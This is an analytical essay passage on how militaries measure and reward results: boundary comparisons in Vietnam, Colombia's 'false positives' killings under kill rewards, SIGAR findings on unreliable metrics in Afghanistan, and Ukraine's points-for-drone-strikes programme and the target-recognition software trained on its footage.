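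The comparison covers 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary. On the Marine side, villages were 56 percentage points less likely to have an armed Viet Cong presence, and attacks on hamlets were 48 points less common. These gaps are very large, since both measures averaged about a third. Schooling and health care were also better on the Marine side. However, the Viet Cong's political organisation was about equally active on both sides, and the difference in a broader index of security was too small to distinguish from chance.

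The boundary comparison is much weaker evidence than the rounding test, because almost any difference between the two services could explain the result. Army officers usually spent six months in a combat post, while marines could spend a full year. If short commands encouraged officers to pursue high body counts, as Askonas argues, the comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of the army's firepower. The Marine side of the boundary also had more roads in 1929, long before the Americans arrived, and possibly more colonial military posts.

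The timing also complicates the comparison. The detailed hamlet data begin in July 1969, and the army took over command of Corps I in March 1970. The opinion surveys, in which people in Corps I were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans, began that same month. Army units had also served in Corps I under Marine command, including the division whose soldiers carried out the massacre at My Lai, in the region's southernmost province. At best, comparing the two sides of the boundary measures the combined and lasting effect of two commands, and it cannot isolate the effect of the body count.

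The historian Austin Long studied a change of command within the same districts, so differences in geography can't explain his results. When the army replaced a Marine division there in 1967, it fired far more ammunition than the Marines had, even on days when it met no enemy. In those districts, 88 percent of its rounds were "harassment and interdiction" fire, aimed at a general area rather than a specific target. People became refugees five times as fast as before. The comparison can't isolate the effect of any one difference between the two services, and the war itself may have been getting worse in those districts.

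### Paying for kills in Colombia

Colombia provides a more direct test of what happens when a government rewards kills. Álvaro Uribe became president in August 2002 after promising to fight the country's two main guerrilla groups, the FARC and the ELN. Over the next six years, soldiers across Colombia abducted civilians or lured them to remote places, killed them, put weapons on their bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these cases "false positives".

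*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) traces the surge in these killings to formal and informal rewards. Soldiers could earn leave, medals, training courses and promotion. One soldier told a United Nations investigator that a kill earned 15 days of leave, and that men tried to earn leave as important holidays approached.

A secret directive of 17 November 2005 set out payments for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups. The payments were meant for civilian informants, but the directive did not clearly exclude soldiers, and some of them were paid. It allowed up to 15 rewards for top leaders and set no limit for low-ranking fighters, who were the easiest to invent. Officers did not need a superior's approval before an operation, and they could justify a killing with intelligence they produced afterwards. A presidential decree of May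 2006 added bonuses of up to 12 months' salary for operations of national importance. These bonuses went to very senior people and did not directly cause the killings, and Uribe revoked the decree a year later.

In 2008, journalists reported that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá. The government then changed the rules and dismissed senior officers. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore treat 2003 to 2008 as the period of strong rewards. The starting date is partly a judgement, since the informal rewards grew gradually before the 2005 directive.

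The figures on civilian deaths come from CINEP, a Jesuit research organisation that collects press reports and accounts from local groups, especially the clergy. This makes them more trustworthy than the army's claims. The government officially counted more than 50,000 guerrillas killed, captured or demobilised between 2002 and 2007, when estimates put their total strength at about 15,000. Recruitment might explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

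In an average municipality, CINEP recorded 0.022 false-positive deaths a year from 2000 to 2002, 0.207 a year while the rewards were in force, and 0.008 a year in 2009 and 2010. Confirmed deaths of real rebels fell from 1.27 a year before the rewards to 0.87 while they were in force. If soldiers had been killing civilians by accident during heavier fighting, both figures should have risen. The timing is strong evidence that something changed in 2003, but the rewards were not the only change, because the peace process with the FARC had just collapsed and the army was growing from about 160,000 to 430,000 soldiers.

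### Colonels, generals and courts

Acemoglu and colleagues compared 893 municipalities to look for a more specific effect of rewards. They reasoned that colonels had more to gain from a high body count than generals, because promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career. Generals had normally commanded brigades, but the army expanded too quickly to find enough of them, so it gave many brigades to colonels.

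In one brigade, for example, a colonel who commanded a special unit confessed to 57 false positives. He said the brigade's commander, also a colonel, set targets for kills, transferred men who missed them and wanted to top the national ranking. After a general took over and began investigating, the brigade's reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60.

Local courts mattered because a soldier who murdered a civilian had to escape their scrutiny. Acemoglu and colleagues measured the quality of each municipality's courts by the share of all complaints against public officials in the late 1990s that concerned judicial staff. Using a share helps to correct for places where people rarely complain about any official. Comparing places with weak and strong courts also helped to distinguish murder from accident. Weak courts make it easier to pass off a dead civilian as a guerrilla, but not to find and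 kill real guerrillas. If the civilian deaths were a by-product of real combat, places with weak courts should not have stood out.

They did stand out. While the rewards were in force, false positives rose more where courts were worse and where colonels commanded more of the brigades. Deaths of real rebels did not rise more where courts were worse. From these results, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated what might have happened under different conditions:

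| Hypothetical change | False-positive cases and deaths | Deaths of real rebels and the clashes that caused them |
|---|---|---|
| Generals command every brigade | 6 to 7% lower | About 2% lower |
| Every municipality has the best court score | 9 to 10% lower | 1 to 2% higher |

These effects are modest. CINEP's data include 1,181 false-positive deaths in these municipalities from 2000 to 2010, and the calculation implies there would have been about 72 fewer with generals in command, or about 112 fewer with better courts. Most of the surge was nationwide, so a comparison between municipalities cannot explain it. The claim that rewards caused most of the killings still depends on the timing, the soldiers' testimony and the wording of the directive.

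Acemoglu and colleagues say that their estimates "do not correspond to causal effects". No process like the rounding of hamlet scores determined which places got colonels and which got generals. The army might have sent colonels to districts where killings were about to rise anyway, although false positives were not already rising faster in those places in 2002. The result for colonels is also less robust than the result for courts. It loses statistical significance when the researchers don't control for the municipalities' other characteristics, and colonels led less than 1 percent of brigades in 2003 and 2004.

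Colonels may have had less experience or less control over their men, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of the extra killings under them. The researchers note that these extra killings disappeared after 2008, even though colonels went on to command a larger share of brigades. Their disappearance does not show that ending the rewards was enough to stop them, because prosecutors, journalists and senior officers all began watching the army more closely at about the same time.

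### Whether the rewards improved security

Acemoglu and colleagues found no evidence that the rewards helped to defeat the guerrillas. Guerrilla attacks did fall by about two thirds, from 0.96 a year in the average municipality before 2003 to 0.33 while the rewards were in force. But if the rewards had caused this fall, attacks should have fallen faster where colonels, who had the most to gain from them, were in command, and they found no such pattern for attacks by guerrillas or by paramilitary groups. Government attacks on these groups became less common in places with more colonels, which suggests that officers may have spent less effort on real fighting.

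The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small benefit. For a municipality where colonels led every brigade, they are consistent with anything from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 6 in the chance of a guerrilla attack during a year. They also don't show whether Uribe's wider campaign worked, since a larger army might have weakened the guerrillas under colonels and generals alike. But the study does undermine the claim that stronger rewards for killing noticeably improved security.

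### The peace court's count

Colombia's Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court set up under the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC, is still establishing how many people died. According to El País' *JEP advierte que habría 21.000 casos adicionales de falsos positivos* (2026), the court raised its total in April 2026 from the 6,402 it announced in 2021 to 7,837, and warned that there could be 21,000 more cases in which the victim is still unidentified. In November it raised the total again, to 7,961 victims between 1990 and 2016, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026). The 2021 figure covered only 2002 to 2008, so some of the increase probably comes from the longer period.

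The total counts victims under investigation, and the court has established the facts of far fewer cases. By June 2026, it had determined 2,374 victims in its main case on these killings and fully identified 1,956 of them, according to El País' *De 2.374 falsos positivos determinados por la JEP* (2026).

The court's figures imply that CINEP recorded fewer than a fifth of the deaths. If it missed the same proportion everywhere, the percentages in the study would hardly change. But reporters and priests may have missed more murders in places with weak courts, where witnesses had more to fear. In that case, the study probably underestimates how much good courts protected people.

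Recent rulings have involved ranks from ordinary soldiers to the top of the army. Semana's *Batallón La Popa* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a retired colonel who had commanded the La Popa battalion accepted responsibility for 38 murders he had failed to prevent. El Espectador's *JEP emite tercera sentencia* (2026) describes the court's third sentence, issued in November against five former soldiers for crimes with 35 victims in the municipality of Dabeiba.

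That same month the court named ten retired generals as responsible for killings between 2005 and 2008. It held that they had helped the crime spread across the country from the highest levels of command, according to El Espectador's *JEP identifica a diez generales como responsables de falsos positivos* (2026). This is consistent with the finding that killings rose more under colonels, who may still have had the strongest personal reasons to seek a high count. But pressure from the top of the army would have reached brigades under both colonels and generals, so comparing the two would not have detected it.

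## What official reviews found in Iraq and Afghanistan

In 2009 the American military deliberately stopped publishing the number of Taliban it had killed, according to Jonathan Schroden's *Military Pressure and Body Counts in Afghanistan* (2019). Schroden studied the war for 13 years at CNA, a research organisation near Washington. For much of that time, commanders judged progress by the quality of Afghan units, the share of the population under government control and the number of successful raids. Inspectors examined some of these figures during the war. The most persistent worked for the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an office Congress created in 2008 to audit American spending on Afghanistan's army, police, power supply and schools.

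### Grades for Afghan units

The United States wanted to hand the war over to Afghan soldiers and police, so it needed to know how well they could fight without help. From 2005 the NATO-led coalition graded Afghan units under the Capability Milestone system, which SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010) describes as the primary measure of the forces' progress. PBS's *Rating System of Afghan Forces 'Not Reliable'* (2010) reports that SIGAR's auditors found the grades unreliable. The United States planned to begin withdrawing troops in July 2011 if conditions allowed, so high grades would have helped to justify leaving. The coalition was also training the Afghans it graded, which gave it another reason to grade generously.

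In April 2012 the Defense Department told Congress that more units had reached the top grade. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that changed definitions were partly responsible. According to a news report quoted by the blog emptywheel, units could now earn the top grade while still relying on foreign advisers, but only 15 of 219 army units (about 7 percent) and almost 40 of 435 police units (about 9 percent) held it. Moving units that relied on advisers into the top grade could raise the number of top-rated units without any of them improving.

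By then the coalition was using a new system, the Commander's Unit Assessment Tool, to rate each unit's manning, training and equipment. SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014) examined whether officers applied it consistently and what would happen to it as American troops left. According to *Watchdog Calls Grades for Afghan Forces Bogus* (2014), the Defense Department had no plan for collecting or checking the ratings during the withdrawal and would have to rely on Afghan forces to rate themselves. During 2014 the coalition began grading whole brigades at once, which could hide a weak battalion among several strong ones. It then classified the grades, a decision SIGAR's head, John Sopko, called "inexplicable" (The World, 2014).

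Some figures were probably reported honestly but were of little use. Americans helped to train more than 100,000 Afghan police, but Government Executive (2017) reports that SIGAR found the trainers included army aviators and infantry officers, and that one officer watched television shows such as *Cops* to learn what to teach. Other figures were invented. Afghan commanders commonly listed nonexistent "ghost soldiers" on payrolls and collected their pay. A headcount could reveal ghost soldiers, but not whether the top grade had become easier to earn or whether trained police could investigate a crime.

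In August 2021 the Taliban took Kabul after much of the Afghan army had surrendered or gone home. The earlier grades could still have been accurate. American aircraft and contractors had left, and many soldiers doubted that the government would survive. A score for manning, training and equipment would not have measured those doubts.

### Money and empty buildings

By March 2019 Congress had provided about $133 billion for reconstruction in Afghanistan, including $83.3 billion for the security forces. Money spent is a measure of performance, and SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2019) gives examples of how poorly it could indicate results. The Defense Department had paid $5.2 million for a border patrol headquarters that nobody had used and the Afghan interior ministry had no plans to use. After 15 years of a $775 million effort to supply power from the Kajaki Dam,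 the agencies responsible had not finished the transmission system, and people in southern Afghanistan had yet to receive the intended benefits.

An official who judged these projects by spending would have seen steady progress. Auditors can check almost any report against the facts, for example by visiting a headquarters and finding it empty, but they cannot establish whether officials with better measures would have built something more useful, or whether the Afghan government would then have survived.

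### The 80 percent goal

In November 2017 General John Nicholson, who commanded Resolute Support, the NATO mission in Afghanistan, called population control the most telling metric in a counterinsurgency. The government controlled about two thirds of the population at the time. He wanted to raise that share to 80 percent in about two years, which he thought would make the Taliban irrelevant.

The figure came from his regional commands, which classified each of the country's 407 districts as contested or as controlled or influenced by the government or the insurgents. Earlier in 2017 the mission had told SIGAR that it was improving the method by making it more subjective and basing it on the regional commanders' informed opinions. The commanders were therefore assessing districts they were responsible for, and their superior had publicly promised a higher number.

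The share of the population under government control did not rise, and by October 2018 it was about 63 percent. The government's share of districts had fallen to 54 percent, from 72 percent in November 2015, according to KUOW's *The U.S. Public Will No Longer Have a Key Data Point*. If the regional commanders were inflating their assessments, they did not inflate them enough to show progress. Outside evidence also suggests a stalemate. ACLED, a project that collects press reports of political violence, recorded 7,345 incidents in Afghanistan in 2017 and 7,399 in 2018.

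In March 2019 Resolute Support told SIGAR that it had stopped making the assessments because they were "of limited decision-making value" to its new commander, General Austin Miller. In SIGAR's podcast *Operation Oversight* (2019), the analyst Heather Robinson said that commands had usually dropped a metric as part of finding a better one, but this time there was no replacement.

Schroden thought the mission stopped assessing district control mainly because its strategy had changed. Nicholson had wanted to protect the population, while Miller wanted to hurt the Taliban until they negotiated, and district control mattered less to that plan. In January 2019 the mission had even cited the flat district figures, a failure by Nicholson's standard, as evidence of the stalemate it considered necessary for a political settlement. Schroden's explanation is plausible, but it does not rule out that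 the mission also wanted to hide a missed target, because missing a target gives a command a good reason to adopt a new goal.

Sopko complained in Marine Corps Times' *Classified or nonexistent* that the Afghans, the Taliban and the American military all knew who controlled each district, and that only American taxpayers did not. If he was right, ending the assessments harmed public oversight more than it harmed commanders' knowledge, and more accurate figures might not have changed how the commanders fought.

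### Connable's alternative

In *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), the RAND researcher Ben Connable compared assessment in Vietnam and Afghanistan and concluded that centralised, quantitative methods suit counterinsurgency poorly. Headquarters adds together figures that mean different things in different places. As in Vietnam, a district with few attacks may be firmly under either side's control.

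National totals can support opposite conclusions even when every report is true. SIGAR published Resolute Support's figures for enemy attacks in 2018 and for the three months from November 2018, and dividing them by the number of months gives these averages:

| Monthly average | 2018 | November 2018 to January 2019 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All enemy attacks | 1,889 | 2,082 | +10% |
| Attacks that killed or wounded someone | 916 | 795 | −13% |

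Attacks were above the previous year's average while harmful attacks were below theirs, and an official could truthfully report either figure. Afghan units did not always report attacks that hurt nobody, so better reporting might explain some of the difference, but determining what had changed required knowledge of the districts.

Connable proposed "contextual assessment", which starts with the units that know an area best. A battalion writes an account of its district, using whatever figures are meaningful there. Each higher headquarters adds its own analysis and keeps the accounts from below, so a general in Kabul can find out why an officer thought a district was improving. The method Resolute Support adopted in 2017 also relied on commanders' judgement, but it reduced each judgement to a category and added up the categories, so the national figure left out the commanders' reasons.

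Written accounts also have weaknesses. An officer can be as optimistic in prose as in a grade, and prose makes districts harder to compare. A review of *Embracing the Fog of War* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* points out that assessment has to inform taxpayers as well as guide strategists. Hundreds of local accounts might help a strategist, but few taxpayers would read them, and the military would probably classify many of them.

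### Enemy dead, officially uncounted

The Defense Department's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection With United States Military Operations* (2019), which covers 2018, says the department has for many years avoided systematically counting enemy dead. Citing the criticism of such metrics in Vietnam, it says a running "body count" might not measure success and "could even be misleading". But Congress had required the department to estimate enemy casualties in each operation that harmed civilians, and Human Rights First (2018) had already accused it of disregarding this requirement in the previous year's report. The department's caution about a bad measure of success was reasonable, but without the estimates Congress could not compare the number of civilians killed in an operation with the number of fighters killed.

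The same 2019 report credits the coalition and its partners with killing "thousands" of fighters from ISIS, the jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria. Officials had been inconsistent for years about giving such counts. In January 2015 the Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, said American forces had killed hundreds of ISIS fighters but refused to get into "an issue of body counts", as Zenko recounts in *Reviewing the Pentagon's ISIS Body Counts*. Later that month the US ambassador to Iraq put the total at more than 6,000. Chuck Hagel, the defence secretary and a Vietnam veteran, responded that he had been in a war with body counts every day, "and we lost that war", according to Time.

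The report offers better evidence of success against ISIS. The group had lost more than 99.5 percent of the territory it once controlled, and more than 4 million displaced people had gone home. Territory was a useful measure because ISIS governed cities that an army could take from it. The report is dated 29 April 2019, one day before SIGAR announced that the command in Afghanistan had stopped measuring territory.

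POGO's *War by the Numbers* (2018) reports that the military resumed publishing Taliban body counts in Afghanistan in January 2018 and stopped that September, when the New York Times asked about it. Schroden found signs that the military went on counting privately. Weekly updates to the acting defence secretary reportedly highlighted the growing number of Taliban killed, and an award ceremony for a returning Ranger battalion cited 1,900 "terrorists" killed or captured. He thought enemy dead were a sensible measure of military pressure, provided commanders also tracked civilian casualties and the Taliban's negotiating positions. But he warned that rewarding units for kills, which the Ranger ceremony came close to doing, would lead to the abuses seen in Vietnam.

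Some of the published figures were wrong. A December 2017 report to Congress said that Afghanistan's elite units conducted about 17 percent of their missions on their own. Stars and Stripes' *Numbers on US counterterrorism efforts in Afghanistan don't add up* (2018) found that the Pentagon later corrected this to 53 percent, or 1,301 of 2,450 missions. The mistake had made the Pentagon's progress look worse, so carelessness is a better explanation than deceit. Both versions listed 450 enemies killed but did not include the size of the enemy force or how quickly it could replace them. MACV had at least tried to estimate replacements when it looked for the crossover point.

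### Ten raids a night

Special operations forces hunted the leaders of al-Qaeda and the Taliban in a cycle of finding a target, raiding or bombing it, and using what they learned to choose the next. Schroden (2026), in *What Have We Learned from the 9/11 Wars?*, writes that General Stanley McChrystal raised his task force's pace in Iraq and Afghanistan from several raids and strikes a week to ten or more a night. Commanders judged accuracy by the "jackpot" rate, the share of raids or strikes that got their intended target. Published estimates for Afghanistan ranged from 50 to 95 percent.

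A higher rate can hide a growing number of mistakes. This table takes three raids a week as the earlier pace and applies the lowest and highest estimates:

| Pace | Raids a year | Jackpot rate | Raids that missed their target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a week | 156 | 50% | 78 |
| 10 a night | 3,650 | 50% | 1,825 |
| 10 a night | 3,650 | 95% | about 180 |

Even if the task force had improved from the worst published rate to the best, the number of raids that missed their target each year would still have more than doubled. Some of these raids would have found an empty house or a different fighter, but others hit the homes of civilians who had little or nothing to do with the insurgency.

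A raid that killed or captured its target did not necessarily weaken the enemy either. Such raids worked fairly well against al-Qaeda, which was small, foreign and hierarchical. The Taliban were 30 to 50 times as numerous, decentralised and entirely Afghan. American forces killed thousands of Taliban commanders and perhaps 10,000 or more fighters, but the movement grew almost continuously. An accurate count of successful raids could therefore indicate progress against al-Qaeda but very little against the Taliban.

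The people who ran the raids had reason to keep the count high. Schroden blames the appeal of simple kill and capture figures and the steady promotion of officers who favoured this approach. He quotes a Navy SEAL who learned from McChrystal that "if you can't get quality, get quantity of missions". Van Horrick (2026) reviews Schroden's book on these operations in *We Owned the Night, We Lost the War*. He observes that officers could measure each target struck, brief it and be rewarded for it. He adds that the number of missions became the only reliable metric amid so much faulty reporting. Its reliability probably made it more attractive, though it did not show whether the Taliban were losing.

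Schroden concludes that the raids were counterproductive. The Taliban's growth shows that killing on this scale was not enough to stop them, but they might have grown even faster without the raids. His argument that wrongful raids turned Afghans against the coalition is plausible, and it fits what Dell and Querubin found about bombing in Vietnam. But he lacks an equally good comparison between similar places that the Americans did and did not raid.

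### Counting dead civilians

The coalition also counted the civilians it harmed. In *Calibrating violence*, Gregory (2022) draws on interviews with senior officials, declassified documents and coalition data to argue that the coalition used these counts as a weapon between 2008 and 2014. In his account, commanders used them to adjust the violence, applying enough force to achieve their aims but not so much that civilian harm defeated those aims.

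Just Security's *Costs of War Can't Be Assessed Without Official Civilian Casualty Estimates* distinguishes counting enemy dead as a sign of success from counting harmed civilians as a cost of war, and argues that the civilian counts have legal and humanitarian benefits. In its 2019 report, the Defense Department says that limiting civilian casualties can further the mission and maintain local support, and that protecting civilians is morally right.

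Gregory and the defenders of counting could agree on every figure and still disagree about commanders' motives. Evidence of how commanders acted in districts whose people already supported the Taliban would help, because killing civilians there harmed the military campaign less. If commanders took just as much care in those districts, they were doing more than adjusting their use of force to suit the campaign.

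Counting civilian casualties probably saved lives, whatever the motive. In 2009 McChrystal, by then commanding the whole war, restricted air strikes on houses because civilian deaths were costing the coalition Afghan support. United Nations figures reproduced by SIGAR show that civilian casualties from air operations fell from 622 in 2009 to 306 in 2010, even as more American troops arrived. Casualties reached a low of 162 in 2014, but most of the troops were leaving by then, so the later decline is weaker evidence that counting helped. They rose to 1,015 in 2018 as the air war intensified.

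By then the military's count had become a poor guide to the harm its aircraft were doing. Both organisations counted the dead and wounded in 2018:

| Cause | United Nations | Resolute Support | Resolute Support's count as a share of the UN's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air operations | 1,015 | 183 | 18% |
| Everything else | 9,978 | 9,031 | 91% |
| Total | 10,993 | 9,214 | 84% |

The two counts nearly agree except on air strikes, which only the coalition and the Afghan government carried out. Dishonesty may explain the gap, but the methods also differed. UN staff visited sites and hospitals and interviewed witnesses when they could, while Resolute Support relied mainly on reports from its own headquarters and Afghan forces, who may never have reached the place a bomb hit. A commander who used the lower figure to adjust his air strikes would have accounted for less than a fifth of the harm the UN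 found.

In Iraq and Syria, the Defense Department counted only reports of civilian harm that it judged more likely than not to be true. Ten reports that each had a 40 percent chance of being true would therefore add nothing to the total, though about four would be true. By March 2019 the department had counted about 793 civilians killed by American action in the two countries in 2017, with 69 reports still to assess. Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars found that the coalition had killed at least 1,600 in the Syrian city of Raqqa in four months of that year, according to The Intercept (2019).

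### What researchers did with the data

The best case for collecting so many figures is that researchers could later use them to answer questions that commanders had got wrong. Bueno de Mesquita, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls and Possibilities of the Measurement Revolution for National Security*, give the example of small aid projects in Iraq. Across the country's 104 districts, those with more projects had more insurgent violence, so aid seemed to make matters worse. But officers had sent the money to the most troubled districts. Two invented districts show how this can mislead:

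| District | Month | Aid projects | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | January | 2 | 10 |
| Calm | February | 4 | 8 |
| Violent | January | 10 | 50 |
| Violent | February | 12 | 46 |

In either month the violent district has more aid and more attacks, but attacks fall in both districts as aid increases. Researchers found the same pattern in the Iraqi data when they compared changes within each district. This is better evidence that aid helped, but it is not conclusive, because officers might have started more projects where they already expected violence to fall.

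Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues concede that the data rarely informed strategy in Afghanistan. They quote a former White House official who said that his colleagues had tried counting troops trained, violence and territory, and that "none of it painted an accurate picture". They also report that leaders often interpreted the figures to suit the message they wanted to send. They recommend teaching officers to reason better about evidence, a subject they themselves teach. That would help an officer who misread the Iraqi aid figures in good faith, but it would do less to stop leaders from interpreting figures to suit their message.

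## Ukraine's points for verified drone strikes

The US Defense Department says it avoids body counts, but Ukraine openly counts enemy losses and rewards units for them. Under the Army of Drones Bonus, also called ePoints, a unit that kills a Russian soldier or destroys a Russian vehicle earns points it can exchange for new drones. The Ministry of Digital Transformation launched the programme as a pilot in August 2024. By mid-2025 it included more than 420 units, about 90 percent of Ukraine's drone forces, according to *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025).

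### From a strike to a new drone

A typical claim begins when a pilot steers a first-person-view drone into the target by watching video from its camera. The video often cuts out just before impact, so a second drone has to film the result. The unit uploads both videos to DELTA, military software that combines drone footage, satellite images and reports from the front into one shared view of the fighting.

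Reviewers in Kyiv watch the videos, decide which unit gets the credit and record the target as hit or destroyed. A verified hit is a strike they have confirmed this way. In mid-2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*.

The unit spends its points on drones, ground robots or jamming equipment through Brave1 Market, a government website that works like an online shop. The state then pays the manufacturer. Laichter (2026) writes in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* that the system is meant to let Kyiv decide which targets matter most while commanders choose the equipment that suits their crews.

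By September 2026, units had ordered more than 750,000 items worth 51.9 billion hryvnias, or about $1.2 billion, according to h.ua's *Міноборони підтвердило затримки з оплатами виробникам за програмою «єБали»* (2026). The Defence Ministry admitted that month that it was paying manufacturers late. The points supplement ordinary supplies and donations, and in many of the units Shevko wrote about in 2025, only 20 percent of the drones came from the programme.

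### Changing the price of a target

The government has often changed the number of points awarded for each type of target. Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the programme as digital minister and was defence minister for the first half of 2026, told the BBC, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes."

| Date | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| By July 2025 | Killing an infantryman earns 6 points, up from 2 | Russia was sending small groups forward on foot or motorbikes |
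| By August 2025 | Destroying a tank earns 8 points, down from 40 | Russia had pulled its equipment back from the front |
| September 2025 | Killing an infantryman earns 12 points | Russia was relying even more on small assault groups |
| Autumn 2025 | Spotting targets, artillery strikes and resupply by robot earn points | Ukraine wanted to reward other useful work and keep people out of danger |
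| March 2026 | New ways of using drones and robots earn extra points | Ukraine wanted to identify and spread good tactics |
| April 2026 | Killing a drone operator earns twice as much as killing an infantryman | A dead operator cannot launch more drones |
| 4 December 2026 | Downing a jet-powered attack drone earns short-range air defence units five times the usual award | These drones are harder to intercept |

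The usual award in the last row is for a Shahed-type drone with a piston engine. Altman (2026) explained in September, in *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving*, that the new jet-powered models use speed and height to evade the cheap interceptors Ukraine depends on. The higher award came more than two months later, so even a government that changes its point values often can lag behind the enemy.

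Crews also earn points for laying mines and evacuating the wounded. According to *Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026), evacuating a wounded comrade by ground robot earns more points than hitting an infantry position.

Outsiders cannot reconstruct the full list of point values, because the values are now secret and published accounts conflict. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported 8 points for a tank and 25 for a drone operator, but two months earlier an officer had told Shevko that an operator was worth 3.2. If the reported values of 8 points for a tank and 12 for an infantryman are both right, a tank's value fell from almost seven infantrymen in July 2025 to less than one in September. But in January 2026 Al-Majdalani still described a tank as worth more than a soldier.

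The early point values had caused a problem that Blanken and Lepore's model would predict. Crews earned far more for hitting a tank than a soldier, and some chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close, according to Shevko. Drone commanders argued about this at a meeting with the head of the armed forces, Oleksandr Syrskyi, and the value of an infantryman rose to 6 points. MACV had no comparable way to give units less credit for killing a guerrilla than for guarding a village.

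It is harder to tell how much the new point values changed what crews did. JL (2025) wrote in a blog summary of a Politico article that an earlier increase in points for infantry had doubled kills in one month. The Independent's *Ukraine military using video game-style reward system* reports that drones killed or wounded 18,000 Russians in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024, and links this to the rise from 6 to 12 points. But Laichter dates that rise to September 2025, so it can explain little of an increase over eleven months.

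Russian losses also tend to rise in autumn and winter, when soldiers have less vegetation to hide in. And some crews may have started filming kills that they had not bothered to claim when a soldier was worth 2 points. A better test would compare which targets the same crews chose before and after a change in point values, when they had several kinds of target within reach.

### What two million hits mean

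In January 2026 the Defence Ministry recorded about 105,800 drone hits. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) gives the October figure as 257,264. The ministry announced on 19 November that the year's total had passed 2 million and that the hits had killed or seriously injured more than 320,000 Russian soldiers.

Hits are a measure of performance, because a hit means only that the drone struck its intended target. The target may have survived, and several drones may have hit the same vehicle. The targets also include motorcycles, boats and other drones, so 2 million hits could mean very different amounts of damage.

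In the ministry's figures, hits have grown much faster than casualties. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* gives the totals for 2025. It calls the casualties "confirmed kills", but they probably include the seriously wounded.

| | 2025 | January to mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 820,000 | over 2 million |
| Hits a month | about 68,000 | about 190,000 |
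| Russians killed or seriously wounded | 240,000 | over 320,000 |
| Casualties a month | 20,000 | about 30,000 |
| Hits per casualty | 3.4 | about 6 |

Monthly hits almost tripled while monthly casualties rose by half. Ukraine may have been destroying many more Russian drones and vehicles, which would be a real gain. But the programme also keeps adding target types. Each addition gives crews a reason to film and submit strikes they might not have reported before, so some of the increase in hits could come from better reporting.

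### Footage that trains software

Developers also use the videos to train software to recognise targets. Avengers Labs, a platform built by the team behind DELTA, holds about 5 million battlefield images, mostly from DELTA, in which people have labelled tanks, artillery, infantry, air defences and drones. The existing Avengers system analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month. Britain gained access to Avengers Labs in August 2026 and Denmark in November.

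Ukraine also encourages crews to use drones with software that recommends targets and steers the drone in the last moments of flight, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'*. The points could therefore influence future attacks through the software as well as the crews.

The software could become biased towards whatever earned points when crews were filming. This is an inference, and none of these reports shows that it has happened. Suppose drones fly over 100 infantrymen and 100 radio antennas, and the software picks out 90 of the men but only 50 of the antennas because it trained on more pictures of infantry. If crews attack only what it picks out, their new footage will contain almost twice as many infantrymen as antennas. Training on that footage could widen the gap.

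Crews also have little reason to submit footage of civilians, decoys or mistaken attacks, and developers need such examples to train software to recognise what is not a target. The developers may already correct for this, since DELTA receives live reconnaissance video as well as claims for points. They could check by testing the software on footage that nobody chose for its points value and comparing its error rates for each kind of target.

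### Another crossover point

In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the "optimal level" of Russian losses was about 50,000 a month, more than the reinforcements Russia could send. This is the crossover point that Westmoreland sought in Vietnam. Zelensky tasked the armed forces with ensuring that level of losses, mainly with drones.

The ministry's figures count only casualties caused by drones, so comparing them with his target requires estimating losses from other weapons. Ukrainian commanders told the BBC in 2025 that drones caused about 70 percent of Russian deaths and injuries. In January 2026 Zelensky credited drones with more than 80 percent of destroyed targets (President of Ukraine, 2026), and their share of casualties may be similar. The table applies both percentages to the average for 2026 and to April, when drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russians.

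| Drones' share of Russian losses | Average monthly losses in 2026 | Losses in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 43,000 | about 50,000 |
| 80% | about 38,000 | about 44,000 |

Ukraine may have reached the target in April, but it probably fell short over the whole year. Fedorov nevertheless said in May that for five months in a row Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilise.

In The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, cautions that the Ukrainian figures do not separate the dead from the wounded, some of whom may return to fight. Suppose Russia loses 45,000 men a month and recruits 40,000. Its army shrinks by 5,000 if none of the 45,000 returns, but grows by 4,000 if one in five does. Taylor and MACV's intelligence staff had a similar argument about the Viet Cong's wounded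 in 1967.

Two analysts the Post interviewed thought the losses were hurting Russia but not deciding the war. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment said Russia could not build up reserves at this rate and might struggle to keep up the pace of its operations. It had postponed expanding its army to replace its losses. But he said "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war, and Ukraine also had to strike further behind the front. Franz-Stefan Gady of the Center for a New American Security thought it reasonable to assume that Russia was losing more men than it recruited, but said it would not run out of manpower and its forces in Ukraine were not shrinking significantly.

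Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has said that his biggest mistake was believing that killing Russian soldiers could stop Russia, according to Gusiev in *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*.

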